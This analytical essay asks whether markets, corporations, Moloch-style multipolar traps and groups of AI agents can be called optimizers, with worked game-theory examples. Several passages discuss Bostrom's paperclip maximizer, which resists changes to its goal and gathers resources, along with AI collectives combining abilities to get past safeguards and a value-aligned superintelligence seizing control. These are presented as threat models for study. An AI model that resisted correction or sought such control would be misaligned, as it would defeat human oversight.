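# Moloch, the market and the corporation as slow AI: describing systems that nobody steers as rogue optimizers

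## What does it mean to call a system that nobody steers an optimizer?

Writers on artificial intelligence and society often personify large systems that nobody controls, describing them as agents that want, choose or plan. They say that the market wants growth, that a corporation is a "slow AI", or that a demon called Moloch drives people into ruinous competition. The serious idea behind this is that such systems optimize for something. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and he classed modern corporations and future superintelligent machines together as "non-human optimizers". He also warned against taking the comparison too far. How far is too far depends on what "optimize" means, and people use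 the word both for a ball rolling into a valley and for a mind that plans.

### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without referring to minds. It must be a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere within a much larger set of starting states, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If a programmer overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, the next steps correct for the change and the answer comes out the same. Most code would crash or give a wrong result after that kind of interference. Billiard balls in motion don't meet the definition, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't meet it either,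 because it keeps water in the bottle but a drop outside has no tendency to go back in.

An optimizer is a system that reliably moves its surroundings towards a narrow set of states from many starting points. Flint prefers to avoid the noun because it suggests that one part does the optimizing and another undergoes it. A tree, for example, grows to full size from a seed or a stump, and no part of it is in charge. The definition is useful for markets and similar systems because one can ask whether the whole system converges without first finding anyone who runs it.

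A river qualifies as an optimizer because rain that falls almost anywhere in its catchment ends up at the mouth, and a bucket of water carried back upstream flows down again. But a high enough dam stops it. In a similar example from Flint, a barrier stops a ball rolling down a valley, while a robot built to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. He treats the difference as one of degree, because the robot can handle more kinds of disturbance.

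A room with a heater and a thermostat qualifies too. It returns to about 20 degrees from a wide range of temperatures, and if someone opens a window the heater runs for longer. It is also easy to redirect, since a small turn of the dial gives the room a new target, while redirecting a river means digging a canal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, the thermostat does not adapt when someone rewires the heater so that it cools. It keeps switching the heater on, and the room gets colder and colder. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices. A rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to fit would do nothing different in a wider one.

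The thermostat fails this stricter test by itself, but the thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts, but the policy it produces generally does not once it is frozen. So whether a system is an agent depends partly on whether one counts the process that made it as part of it.

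A chess program steers towards checkmating its opponent. It can do this from a huge number of positions, recalculating after an unexpected reply and even sacrificing its queen if that helps. But an ordinary chess program acts only through moves on the board, and does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

The definition therefore counts the river, the thermostat and the chess program as optimizers, which may seem too generous. A reviewer writing beneath Flint's essay objects that bacteria and a warming climate would count as well, although they pose very different risks and need very different solutions. According to the reviewer, the definition leaves out learning. An agent that learns can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The objection is a good one, because someone who knows only that a system is an optimizer knows very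 little about how to stop it.

### The paperclip maximizer

The optimizer that people in AI safety worry about is much more like the robot than the river. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

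Part of the danger is that the goal doesn't change. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can work out that it would make fewer of them if it had a different goal, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) allows exceptions. For example, an AI might rewrite its goals to win the trust of trading partners who could inspect them.

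An optimizer also searches for means to its goal. Survival, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal, so Bostrom expects AIs with very different goals to pursue them. A modest goal doesn't obviously prevent this. An AI told to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to keep checking that it had really made 32, as long as its goals gave it nothing better to do.

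The last ingredient is indifference rather than hostility. The machine's goal gives people no weight, and Bostrom notes that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources". More intelligence would not change this, because on his view almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine might fully understand what people value and still give it no weight.

It is a little odd that people who personify markets and companies favour this example, because Bostrom was arguing against personification. He opens the 2012 paper with a driver who says that the car "didn't want to start", and warns that an artificial mind need not share any human motive. The machine in his thought experiment has no greed or spite, but it has a goal, represented somewhere inside it, and a planner that works towards that goal. A market may well be as indifferent as the paperclip maximizer,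 but we would need separate evidence that it also protects a fixed goal or searches for new ways to reach one.

### Dennett's intentional stance

People have good reason to talk about what a thing wants, even when they doubt that it wants anything, because doing so often helps them predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory on this fact. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes several strategies for predicting a thing's behavior. From the physical stance, you work from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do, so you can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict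 that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

The intentional stance is often the only practical one to take toward a chess program. We might say that the program won't take the knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Dennett also tells of an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can sometimes be tricked into a worse one, so you protect a water pump by offering the lightning a better path.

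If lightning counts as an optimizer, does anything not count? Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put. The prediction is correct, but Dennett replies that the story adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes a related point with mathematics. Economists describe an agent's goal with a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. If *U* assigns the same number to every outcome, every action is a best action. Any system then maximizes *U* perfectly whatever it does, so describing it as a maximizer of *U* predicts nothing about its behaviour.

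Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a successful prediction shows. For Dennett, we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is objective. He imagines Martians who can compute the path of every particle on Wall Street. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that a broker could have ordered the same 500 shares, to the same effect, with quite different finger movements. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) defends nearly the opposite position, that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. These positions are closer than they sound. The fit depends on the model, but once someone has chosen a model and written down its predictions, the number that come true is an objective fact. The fit can also be partial, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*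 (2024) is about the extent to which a system can be seen as optimizing a goal.

Dennett also claims, more contentiously, that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason to hesitate before attributing desires to a thermostat. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. The animal's desire for food unifies them. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing desires to it does not unify its behaviour in the same way.

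### Tendency, as-if goal and held goal

Someone who says that a system "wants" an outcome could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the system has a tendency, meaning that it usually ends up in that kind of state. A stronger claim is that it has an as-if goal, meaning that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it maximizes some quantity, whether or not anyone wants that quantity. The strongest is that the outcome is a held goal, meaning that some person, organization or AI (a goal-holder) represents it as a goal and will try new means when the old ones stop working.

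Dense traffic tends to jam, which can be checked by running traffic repeatedly from different starting arrangements and watching where it ends up. Researchers in Japan put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 kilometres an hour. Traffic flowed freely at first. Then small variations in speed built up as each driver adjusted to the car in front, and cars came to a standstill, although the track had no bottleneck. A result like this justifies forecasting jams at this density and suggests fewer cars as a remedy, but it gives no reason to think that anything would oppose the remedy.

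For an as-if goal it helps to look at how drivers choose between routes. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, 1,000 drivers have two roads to pick from. The wide road always takes one minute. The narrow road takes *x*/1000 minutes when *x* drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one, and practically everyone ends up on it. Together they spend 1,000 minutes travelling. Had they split evenly they would have spent 750. Traffic therefore does not behave as if it minimized total delay, which would be the natural guess. It behaves as if it minimized something else:

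Φ(*x*) = (1/1000 + 2/1000 + … + *x*/1000) + (1000 − *x*)

When one more driver switches to the narrow road, Φ changes by (*x* + 1)/1000 − 1, which is exactly the change in that driver's own travel time. So every switch that saves a driver time lowers Φ, and drivers stop switching when no switch can lower it further. Φ is 500.5 when everybody takes the narrow road and 625.25 when drivers split evenly between the two. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that such a quantity exists whenever the delay on each road depends only on how many drivers use it.

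No driver cares about Φ. We can test whether it is a good as-if goal by changing the roads, calculating the new minimum and checking whether traffic moves there. If it does, planners can use the formula to predict the effect of a toll. For example, a toll on the narrow road that bothers each driver as much as half a minute's delay would move the minimum to roughly the even split. But planners can't conclude that traffic will resist the toll to keep Φ unchanged.

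Suppose protesters block a motorway by driving slowly in a convoy. From a helicopter, it might look like any other jam. When the police clear the motorway, an ordinary jam disappears, but the protesters regroup on the next road. William James described this difference in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. Air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, but a frog in the same position escapes by first swimming down, away from the air, and then around the rim.

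Real traffic makes the test harder to apply. Suppose a city widens a road, the faster journeys attract more drivers, and a year later the jam is back. Thousands of drivers brought it back while trying to get to work, and none of them was aiming for a jam, though it looks as though the jam itself had found a way around the change. If a better train line took them to work instead, nobody would step in to restore the jam. To apply the test, one has to find out who did the rerouting and what they were trying to reach.

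The test can mislead in both directions. Something with a goal will fail it, as the filings do, if it hasn't noticed the obstacle or has no way round it. Something without a goal may also pass. James reports that when experimenters put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot, and after they amputated that foot, it would often use the left one. Some physiologists inferred a purpose in the spinal cord, but James left open whether they were right. Rerouting is best treated as strong evidence of a goal, and the evidence is stronger when the detours are more varied and unfamiliar. Good evidence of a goal justifies expectations that would make no sense for an ordinary traffic jam. The police can bargain with the protesters or deter them, and should be ready for tactics they haven't seen before.

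### Why this matters for groups of AI agents

An AI collective is a set of AI agents whose actions affect one another, with or without a shared task or a coordinator. Jørgensen and colleagues mention several ways a collective could do damage. Competitive pressure may lead individually rational agents to use up a shared resource. Agents with harmless abilities may combine them to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Simple systems may also accidentally form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. Any of these would be a case of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system brings about and what the people it affects or serves want. An engineer who inspected the agents one at a time might find nothing wrong.

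The right response depends on which claim is true of the group. If agents drain a common pool because each takes whatever benefits it, the collective has a tendency and perhaps an as-if goal. There is no ringleader to look for, and a quota or a price may work as the toll does on the narrow road. If the group has come to hold a goal, the agents will look for a way around the quota. Researchers have begun to develop formal tests to tell such groups apart. Until those tests are reliable, an operator who sets a quota should keep watching how the agents respond.

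## What is Moloch, and why does a trap that everyone hates persist?

Moloch is the best-known name for a harmful system without a ringleader. In the Hebrew Bible, Leviticus forbids the Israelites to give their children to Molech, and in the second book of Kings, King Josiah desecrates the place outside Jerusalem where people burned their sons and daughters. Scholars dispute what the word meant. Otto Eissfeldt argued in 1935 that it named a kind of sacrifice and that no such god had ever existed, because inscriptions from Carthage and its neighbours use the same consonants, *mlk*, for an offering, which could be a lamb. John Day and others who think Molech was a god point out that Leviticus condemns people for "whoring after" Molech, which would be a strange phrase to use about a ritual.

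In the second part of "Howl" (1956), the poet Allen Ginsberg turned Moloch into a whole civilization, with skyscraper windows for eyes and armies for fingers, and blamed it for destroying the best minds of his generation. Scott Alexander took the poem as the starting point for his 2014 blog essay "Meditations on Moloch". People now use the name for races between AI developers, and *Moloch's Bargain* applies it to an experiment in which language models competed for customers and voters.

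Alexander wanted to know who keeps a system going when everybody in it hates it. He doesn't believe Moloch exists, but he thinks imagining a demon in charge makes it easier to see "the degree to which the system isn't an agent". We look for a villain, find nobody, and have to explain the harm by what ordinary participants stand to gain or lose. Later in the essay, though, he says in a single sentence that competition and optimization are blind and that they "fully intend to deny us even one lousy galaxy". His examples are evidence of tendencies, and in some cases of as-if goals, but they are not evidence that anything intends the result.

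### From electric shocks to arms races

The essay's first example is a dystopia without a dictator, an idea Alexander found in Bostrom. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. The first is that everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. The second is that if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must unite to kill that person. You shock yourself because the others would kill you if you didn't, and they would kill you because they fear being killed themselves. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

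The country's rules survive only because people expect one another to enforce them. If that expectation went away, everyone could stop obeying at once. The blogger Artir, who replied to the essay at length on his site Nintil, imagines how this might begin. Somebody says at a family dinner that the system is senseless. The rules require his relatives to kill him, but they are fond of him and agree with him, and each of them tells a few trusted friends. The plan fails if anyone at the table is an informer, and a real regime of this kind would reward informers.

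Most of Alexander's fourteen examples are harder to escape. He calls them multipolar traps, situations in which each participant's best move leaves all of them worse off and none can escape alone. In ten, the competition is intense. These include arms races, parents who both take jobs to outbid other parents for houses near good schools, and governments that cut taxes to lure businesses from one another. In the other four, something limits the competition, but people still waste resources. For example, scientists may know of a better statistical method, but one who adopts it alone will get fewer striking results than her rivals.

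According to Alexander, one principle unites them. People competing for something get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance get ahead, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, without the thing they gave up. If two hostile countries both double their missiles, neither is safer and both have less money for schools.

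A trap that everyone hates can persist in two different ways. A sweatshop owner may want to pay his workers more but know that cheaper rivals would then bankrupt him. An enforceable agreement with those rivals would free him at once. Alexander also describes rats that live on an island and make art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food leaves slightly more descendants, and after enough generations no rat makes art. This is selection, a change in a population because some members survive or multiply more than others, and it works even if no rat notices an incentive. Persuading some of the rats to go back to art would achieve little, because those rats would die out.

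Several readers doubted that there was one idea here. Artir asked what value anyone sacrifices in the prisoner's dilemma, another of the fourteen examples, and pointed out that a cancer cell doesn't decide to defect. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), one commenter saw a mixture of externalities (costs that fall on outsiders), unequal information and other things. Another noted that the economist Robert Frank already had a name, "positional arms race", for contests in which everyone's spending cancels out. I think the critics are right that the traps need different cures. In one example, an auction's odd rules can lead somebody to pay ten dollars for a one-dollar bill, and a clear explanation beforehand would probably save most bidders. An explanation wouldn't help the fish farmers discussed below, who understand their situation perfectly and are still stuck.

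### Four restraints

Alexander gives four reasons why competition hasn't eliminated things like poetry that don't help people win. Two of them are excess resources and physical limits. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to reach it have more food than they can eat, so they don't need to be efficient until others arrive. He thinks humanity is living through a similar time. Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who stops feeding his slaves to save money gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants to outbreed its neighbours still has to wait nine months for each baby.

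The third restraint, which he calls utility maximization, is that competitors often win by giving people what they want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation fighting for survival can't let its coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and it can't make the work too miserable, or Ethiopians will go elsewhere. This protection is limited. If the owners find a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers ill, and the customers don't know, the plantations that use it will do better. If a baby boom produces five applicants for every job, the owners can cut wages. The restraint also doesn't protect a rare bird that nests on the land, because the bird is neither a customer nor a worker.

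The last of these is coordination, which Alexander says requires an agreement and some way to enforce it. Governments provide both, but so do students who shun classmates for cheating.

He is pessimistic because he expects technology to weaken these restraints. Robots don't need food or sleep. Once people can create new workers by copying them, the population can grow until it has used up any surplus. If a robot picks coffee better and more cheaply than a person, the plantation no longer has a reason to please its workers, and people without wages are no use to it as customers either. He is less certain about technology's effect on coordination. The internet helps people organize, but it also helps them build markets that no government can trace, and he thinks trying to coordinate with a superintelligence that held more than half of all power would be useless.

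All of this shows only that the restraints could fail. Armstrong replied that optimization may stop somewhere tolerable. If a political party does best with 80 per cent fluff and 20 per cent substance, competition pushes every party towards that mixture, and the substance survives. In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge asked whether human values might survive among many competing AIs, and suggested that competition might even favour friendship, play and curiosity. A commenter on the LessWrong version disagreed, partly because AIs might merge or copy themselves instead. Nobody has yet seen how such a competition ends, so both views are guesses about what advanced AIs would find efficient.

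### The fish farms

The fish farms are the example Alexander cares about most. They come from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, his critique of libertarianism, and in "Meditations on Moloch" he jokes that its next edition will consist of this one example pasted in two hundred times. He first wrote the FAQ in 2010, according to Artir's rebuttal, *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*. When Alexander reposted his FAQ in 2017, he warned that it no longer fully reflected his views.

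A thousand competing companies each run a fish farm on the same lake. In clean water a farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. If all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700.

Suppose that *k* farms are running without a filter. Every farm then loses *k* dollars to dirty water, so

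a filtering farm earns 1000 − 300 − *k* = 700 − *k*,

an unfiltered farm earns 1000 − *k*.

A farmer called Steve considers switching off his filter. He earns 700 − *k* dollars with it on. With it off, there is one more polluter, so he earns 1000 − (*k* + 1), or 999 − *k*. He gains $299 whatever the others do, because *k* cancels out. The other 999 farms lose a dollar each. Total profit therefore falls by $700 each time a farmer switches off a filter, from $700,000 when everyone filters to zero when nobody does.

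| Farms without a filter | A filtering farm earns | An unfiltered farm earns | All farms together earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Steve does well as long as he is the only one who switches off his filter. Once more than 300 farms have done so, even the unfiltered ones earn less than the $700 that everybody started with. Steve may regret his decision by then, but switching his filter back on would still cost him $299 a month. The trap persists because hating it gives no farmer a reason to act differently. Trust helped at the family dinner, but it doesn't help here, because a farmer who is certain that all the others will keep filtering still gains $299 a month by stopping.

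In Alexander's story, Steve gets nearly everyone to sign a pact to use filters, but one farmer, Mike, refuses. Mike earns $999 while the others earn $699, and soon they start disconnecting their filters too. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because the waste would drift between them. Alexander writes that the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter.

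As evidence that real people behave like this, he cites the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland, where nobody wanted to catch less if competitors would take the difference. This case is more complicated than the lake. Canada had set catch limits for years before it closed the fishery in 1992, but government scientists had overestimated the number of fish, and ministers sometimes allowed bigger catches than the scientists advised. Better incentives for the crews would not have corrected the scientists' error.

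### What the lake maximizes

The drivers in the previous section lowered a quantity called Φ whenever they switched to a faster road, although none of them cared about it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in a 1996 paper called "Potential Games". A game has an exact potential if there is a single function *P* of everybody's choices such that, whenever one player *i* changes their choice and the others stay put,

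change in player *i*'s payoff = change in *P*.

This is a demanding condition, because the same *P* has to work for every player. If it holds and the number of possible situations is finite, players who keep making changes that benefit themselves must eventually stop, because every such change raises *P* and they can never return to a situation they have left. They stop when nobody can gain by making a change alone.

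For the lake, *P* = 299*k*, where *k* is the number of unfiltered farms. *P* rises by 299 when a farmer switches a filter off and falls by 299 when a farmer switches one on, and that farmer's own profit changes by the same amount. So the lake behaves as if it were maximizing the number of unfiltered farms. *P* reaches its maximum of 299,000 when all the farmers are polluting and none of them is earning anything. Nobody has this $299,000, because *P* adds up what each farmer gained by switching off a filter but leaves out what each lost when the others did the same.

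This gives "Moloch wants the lake dirty" a precise meaning. Nobody has the goal of a dirty lake, but treating the system as if it had that goal predicts exactly how the lake will end up.

Many groups have no potential. In one game, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they don't. Whoever is losing can gain $2 by turning their coin over, then the other player can gain $2 by doing the same, and after four turns the coins are back where they began. A potential would have to rise by 2 four times and finish at its starting value, which is impossible. Monderer and Shapley proved that a potential exists exactly when the movers' gains and losses cancel out around every four-step loop like this one, in which two players each switch and switch back. In the lake they do: 299 + 299 − 299 − 299 = 0.

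A group may therefore not be optimizing for anything, even when every member is selfish and perfectly rational. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a looser version of this point in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to one on land. The most natural reading of Alexander's principle assumes that there is such a scale.

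If the local authority charges a farm $400 a month for running without a filter, an unfiltered farm earns 600 − *k*. A farmer who switches a filter off goes from 700 − *k* to 599 − *k*, a loss of $101. The potential becomes −101*k*, which is highest when *k* is zero. In the fully polluted lake, every farm now loses $400 a month. The first farmer to switch a filter on gains $101, cutting the loss to $299. Each farmer who follows gains the same amount, until every farm is filtering, earning $700 and paying no fee. A $200 fee would be too small, because a farmer would still gain $99 by polluting and the lake would stay polluted.

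A single by-law has reversed the as-if goal, and the system does nothing to resist, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have had a reason to stop anyone who tried to change its goal. Alexander has a better comparison, likening incentives to terrain and institutions to rivers, whose course people can change by levelling ground and digging canals. Any resistance to the fee will come from a person such as Mike, who might bribe the inspector or run his filter only on inspection days. The authority can look for Mike, fine him or negotiate with him, none of which it can do with 299*k*.

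### Can the farmers escape by themselves?

Somebody still has to set the fee, and Alexander's critics think he gives up on the farmers too quickly. Artir mainly objects that the essay seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish. He suggests that if they were 95 per cent selfish, most of the reason for gloom would disappear.

Suppose a farmer on the lake values each dollar that goes to another farmer as much as *a* dollars of his own. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the others $999 in total, so to him it is worth 299 − 999*a*. That is positive until *a* reaches about 0.3. If *a* is 0.05, switching off is still worth about $249 to him, though he would leave the filter on if it cost only $40. A little kindness is therefore enough when cleaning up is cheap compared with the harm, but the filter in Alexander's lake is too expensive for that.

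Artir makes a stronger point when he says that people usually meet more than once. Suppose every farmer filters until someone cheats, and then they all stop for good. A cheat gets $999 once and nothing afterwards, instead of $700 every month. Cheating pays only if a dollar next month is worth less than about 30 cents to him today. The scheme's weakness is that one broken filter could ruin a thousand farms. People also cooperate more than the theory of selfish players predicts, even when they meet only once. In a 2013 study, Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange had inmates of a German women's prison play the prisoner's dilemma. More than half of the inmates cooperated, a higher share than among the students who played it.

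His best proposal is a contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed, and that a court will then enforce. Steve's pact failed because Mike could stay out and profit from other people's filters. Under this contract, if Mike refuses, there are no filters, and refusing costs him $700 a month.

But Mike's signature is now extremely valuable, so he can demand a payment from each of the other 999 farmers before he gives it. Artir accepts that a court might then have to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake. The farmers could also settle for fewer signatures. If just 301 farms bound themselves to filter, each would earn $1 a month, which is better than nothing. But the other 699 would each earn $301, so every farmer would rather stay out of the agreement.

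A court is an enforcement mechanism, so Artir and Alexander agree more than they seem to. Both think the farmers need a rule that someone will enforce. They disagree about whether it has to come from a ruler, and there is good evidence on that from outside the blogs. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, collected cases of people who had managed shared resources themselves. One case in her *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative listed named spots far enough apart that the nets didn't interfere. Every September the fishers drew lots for a starting place, and each day every boat moved along by one, so that everybody got a turn at the best water. Policing the system took little effort, since a fisher whose turn had come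 for a good spot would go there and find anyone who had taken it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter.

Alexander repeatedly says in the essay that the better arrangement is obvious from a "god's-eye view" but out of reach from within the system. That is true of one farmer acting alone, but the fishers of Alanya reached a better arrangement together, without a king and without dividing up the sea. Ostrom's evidence is limited, since she chose many of her cases because they had lasted, and she also describes failures, including other Turkish fisheries with more boats and less agreement about who belonged. In the groups that succeeded, people generally knew who the members were, could watch one another and punished first offences lightly. It is much harder to imagine a thousand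 competing companies doing this, let alone every country that shares the atmosphere.

### The gardener

Alexander proposes a far more drastic remedy than a fee. Whoever coordinates one group is usually competing with someone else. A country that protects its people from destructive competition still faces foreign armies and firms, and must keep making sacrifices to survive. He concludes that the only way out is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe", meaning a superintelligence that shares human values and can suppress every competitor. Earlier in the essay, he acknowledges that perfect coordination from above might bring a Stalin, and calls the choice between tyranny and disorder a really hard problem.

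A human ruler would not be enough to end the trap. Alexander describes a monarch as somebody who has "permanently won all competitions", but real monarchs depend on generals and officials who may prefer someone else. The King of the Lake would need inspectors, and Mike could bribe them.

A superintelligence might not have that weakness, which makes the prospect more alarming. Carlsmith (2024), in *When "yang" goes wrong*, observes that Alexander has picked a side by the end of his own essay and will accept the risk of a tyrant like Stalin. Before anyone does that, Carlsmith wants to know how badly good values compete and how much coordination to expect from minds smarter than ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, seems to think that sufficiently rational agents would avoid these traps. If he is right, much of the case for a gardener disappears.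 Carlsmith also notes that we fear the paperclip maximizer because it would take control of everything for the sake of its own values, and the gardener would do the same for the sake of ours. People have learned from history to distrust anyone who seeks that much power, whatever the stated purpose.

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith argues that "Meditations on Moloch" runs two problems together. In one, competition leaves all the participants worse off, so they all have a reason to agree to stop. In the other, some values make agents better at competing. This second problem would not arise if a good agent could copy whatever a ruthless one does to gain power and then use the power differently. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a name he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and thinks it may well be false. His main example is an agent he compares to a locust, which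 wants only to grow and consume. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximizer would agree to a slower race because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but the locust has no reason to agree because it likes things as they are.

The same thing could happen on the lake. Suppose one farm breeds a fish that thrives in foul water. Its owner wouldn't hate the pollution and would fight the fee. Among the rats, the change has already gone further. At first most of them would have welcomed an agreement to protect art, but after enough generations the only rats left are ones that never cared for art. They aren't trapped, although the original rats lost something they loved.

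All the farmers would vote for the $400 fee because the trap hurts every one of them. But if one side prefers the competition, somebody has to hold that side back by force or prevent it from existing. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating locust-like agents and limits on growth, reproduction and the settlement of space. These remind him of the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children to stop them overthrowing him. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this kind of control, which leaves him closer to Alexander than his warnings about Stalin suggest.

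## Does the market, or capital, pursue anything?

One short formula predicts where a thousand identical fish farms will end up, but a market economy contains millions of people who want different things. Even so, writers have described it as a being with its own purposes since the eighteenth century.

### Smith, Marx and Land

Adam Smith mentions an invisible hand only once in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), while arguing against restrictions on imports. He writes that a merchant who invests at home, where he can keep an eye on his money, also adds to his country's income, and so is led by the hand "to promote an end which was no part of his intention". Smith says only that this happens frequently. Later economists made stronger claims. Waldmann (2014), in *Welfare Economics*, quotes the textbook author Greg Mankiw, who teaches that free markets lead buyers and sellers to an equilibrium that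 maximizes their total benefit. On this view, the market behaves as if it had the goal of maximizing that benefit. Waldmann objects that many allocations are efficient, and that nobody can rank them without making value judgements.

Karl Marx personified capital instead. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he contrasts a weaver, who sells linen to buy a Bible, with a capitalist, who spends money on goods in order to sell them for more money. The weaver is finished once he has his Bible, but the capitalist ends up with more of what he started with and can begin again. Marx wrote that value moving through this endless circuit becomes an "automatic subject", and that the capitalist is capital personified. In a manuscript from a few years earlier, he compared capital that earns compound interest to Moloch demanding the whole world as a sacrifice. But Marx also mocked people who mistake relations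 between human beings for powers of things, and he explained the circuit by competition. A capitalist who stops reinvesting loses to rivals who don't, just as a sweatshop owner who raised wages would lose to rivals who didn't.

The British philosopher Nick Land seems to mean literally that capital pursues an end. In a 1993 essay, "Machinic Desire", he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". In a conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) said that this identity was the one question that had guided all his work for two decades. By "teleological identity" he means that capitalism and AI have the same end, and that capitalism has been turning into AI all along.

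A critic in Epoch Magazine replies that Land inflates a historical tendency into a principle about what exists. The tendency is real, since profits buy better machines, which earn more profits. But a forest fire also sustains itself with its own heat, and it has no goal. To show that capital has one, Land would need cases in which capital got around an obstacle without any owner, manager or lender finding the way. The usual examples don't qualify. When money pours out of a country because its government is about to tax bank deposits, people say that capital has fled, but individual customers moved the money, and the banks' records identify them.

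### Hayek and the missing list of ends

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the word "economy" was misleading when applied to a market. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he reserved it for a household, a farm or a firm, where somebody decides which ends matter most and allots the available means to them. A market order has no single ranking of ends. He called it a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb for exchanging, and thought its great merit was that people could help one another without agreeing on what they were trying to achieve. For example, a paper mill can supply both a church and the publisher of an atheist magazine.

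The market can still respond to trouble in a way that looks purposeful. In a 1945 essay, Hayek imagined that tin becomes scarce. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin or switch to something else, most of them without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The overall response resembles James's frog swimming around the rim of the jar, but each manufacturer changes course only because it wants to keep selling cans.

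Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Digital Gorilla*. They want the law to treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises, so they need a rule for what counts as one. Their rule is that others must organize their behaviour around the thing, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. They argue that some AI systems pass, but that "a market is a coordination mechanism, not an actor", because nobody can trace its results back to a recognizable source that decided on them.

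The price of housing comes close to passing. A family can't avoid it and has to plan around it. But they have nobody to ask to reverse it, whereas if a bank's fraud-detection software freezes their account, they can demand that the bank reverse the decision. This distinction is useful, but it is less clear when one company's software runs the whole market. A ride-hailing fare, for example, comes from an identifiable program that the company could change, though passengers may feel that they are facing supply and demand.

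### The weighted sum

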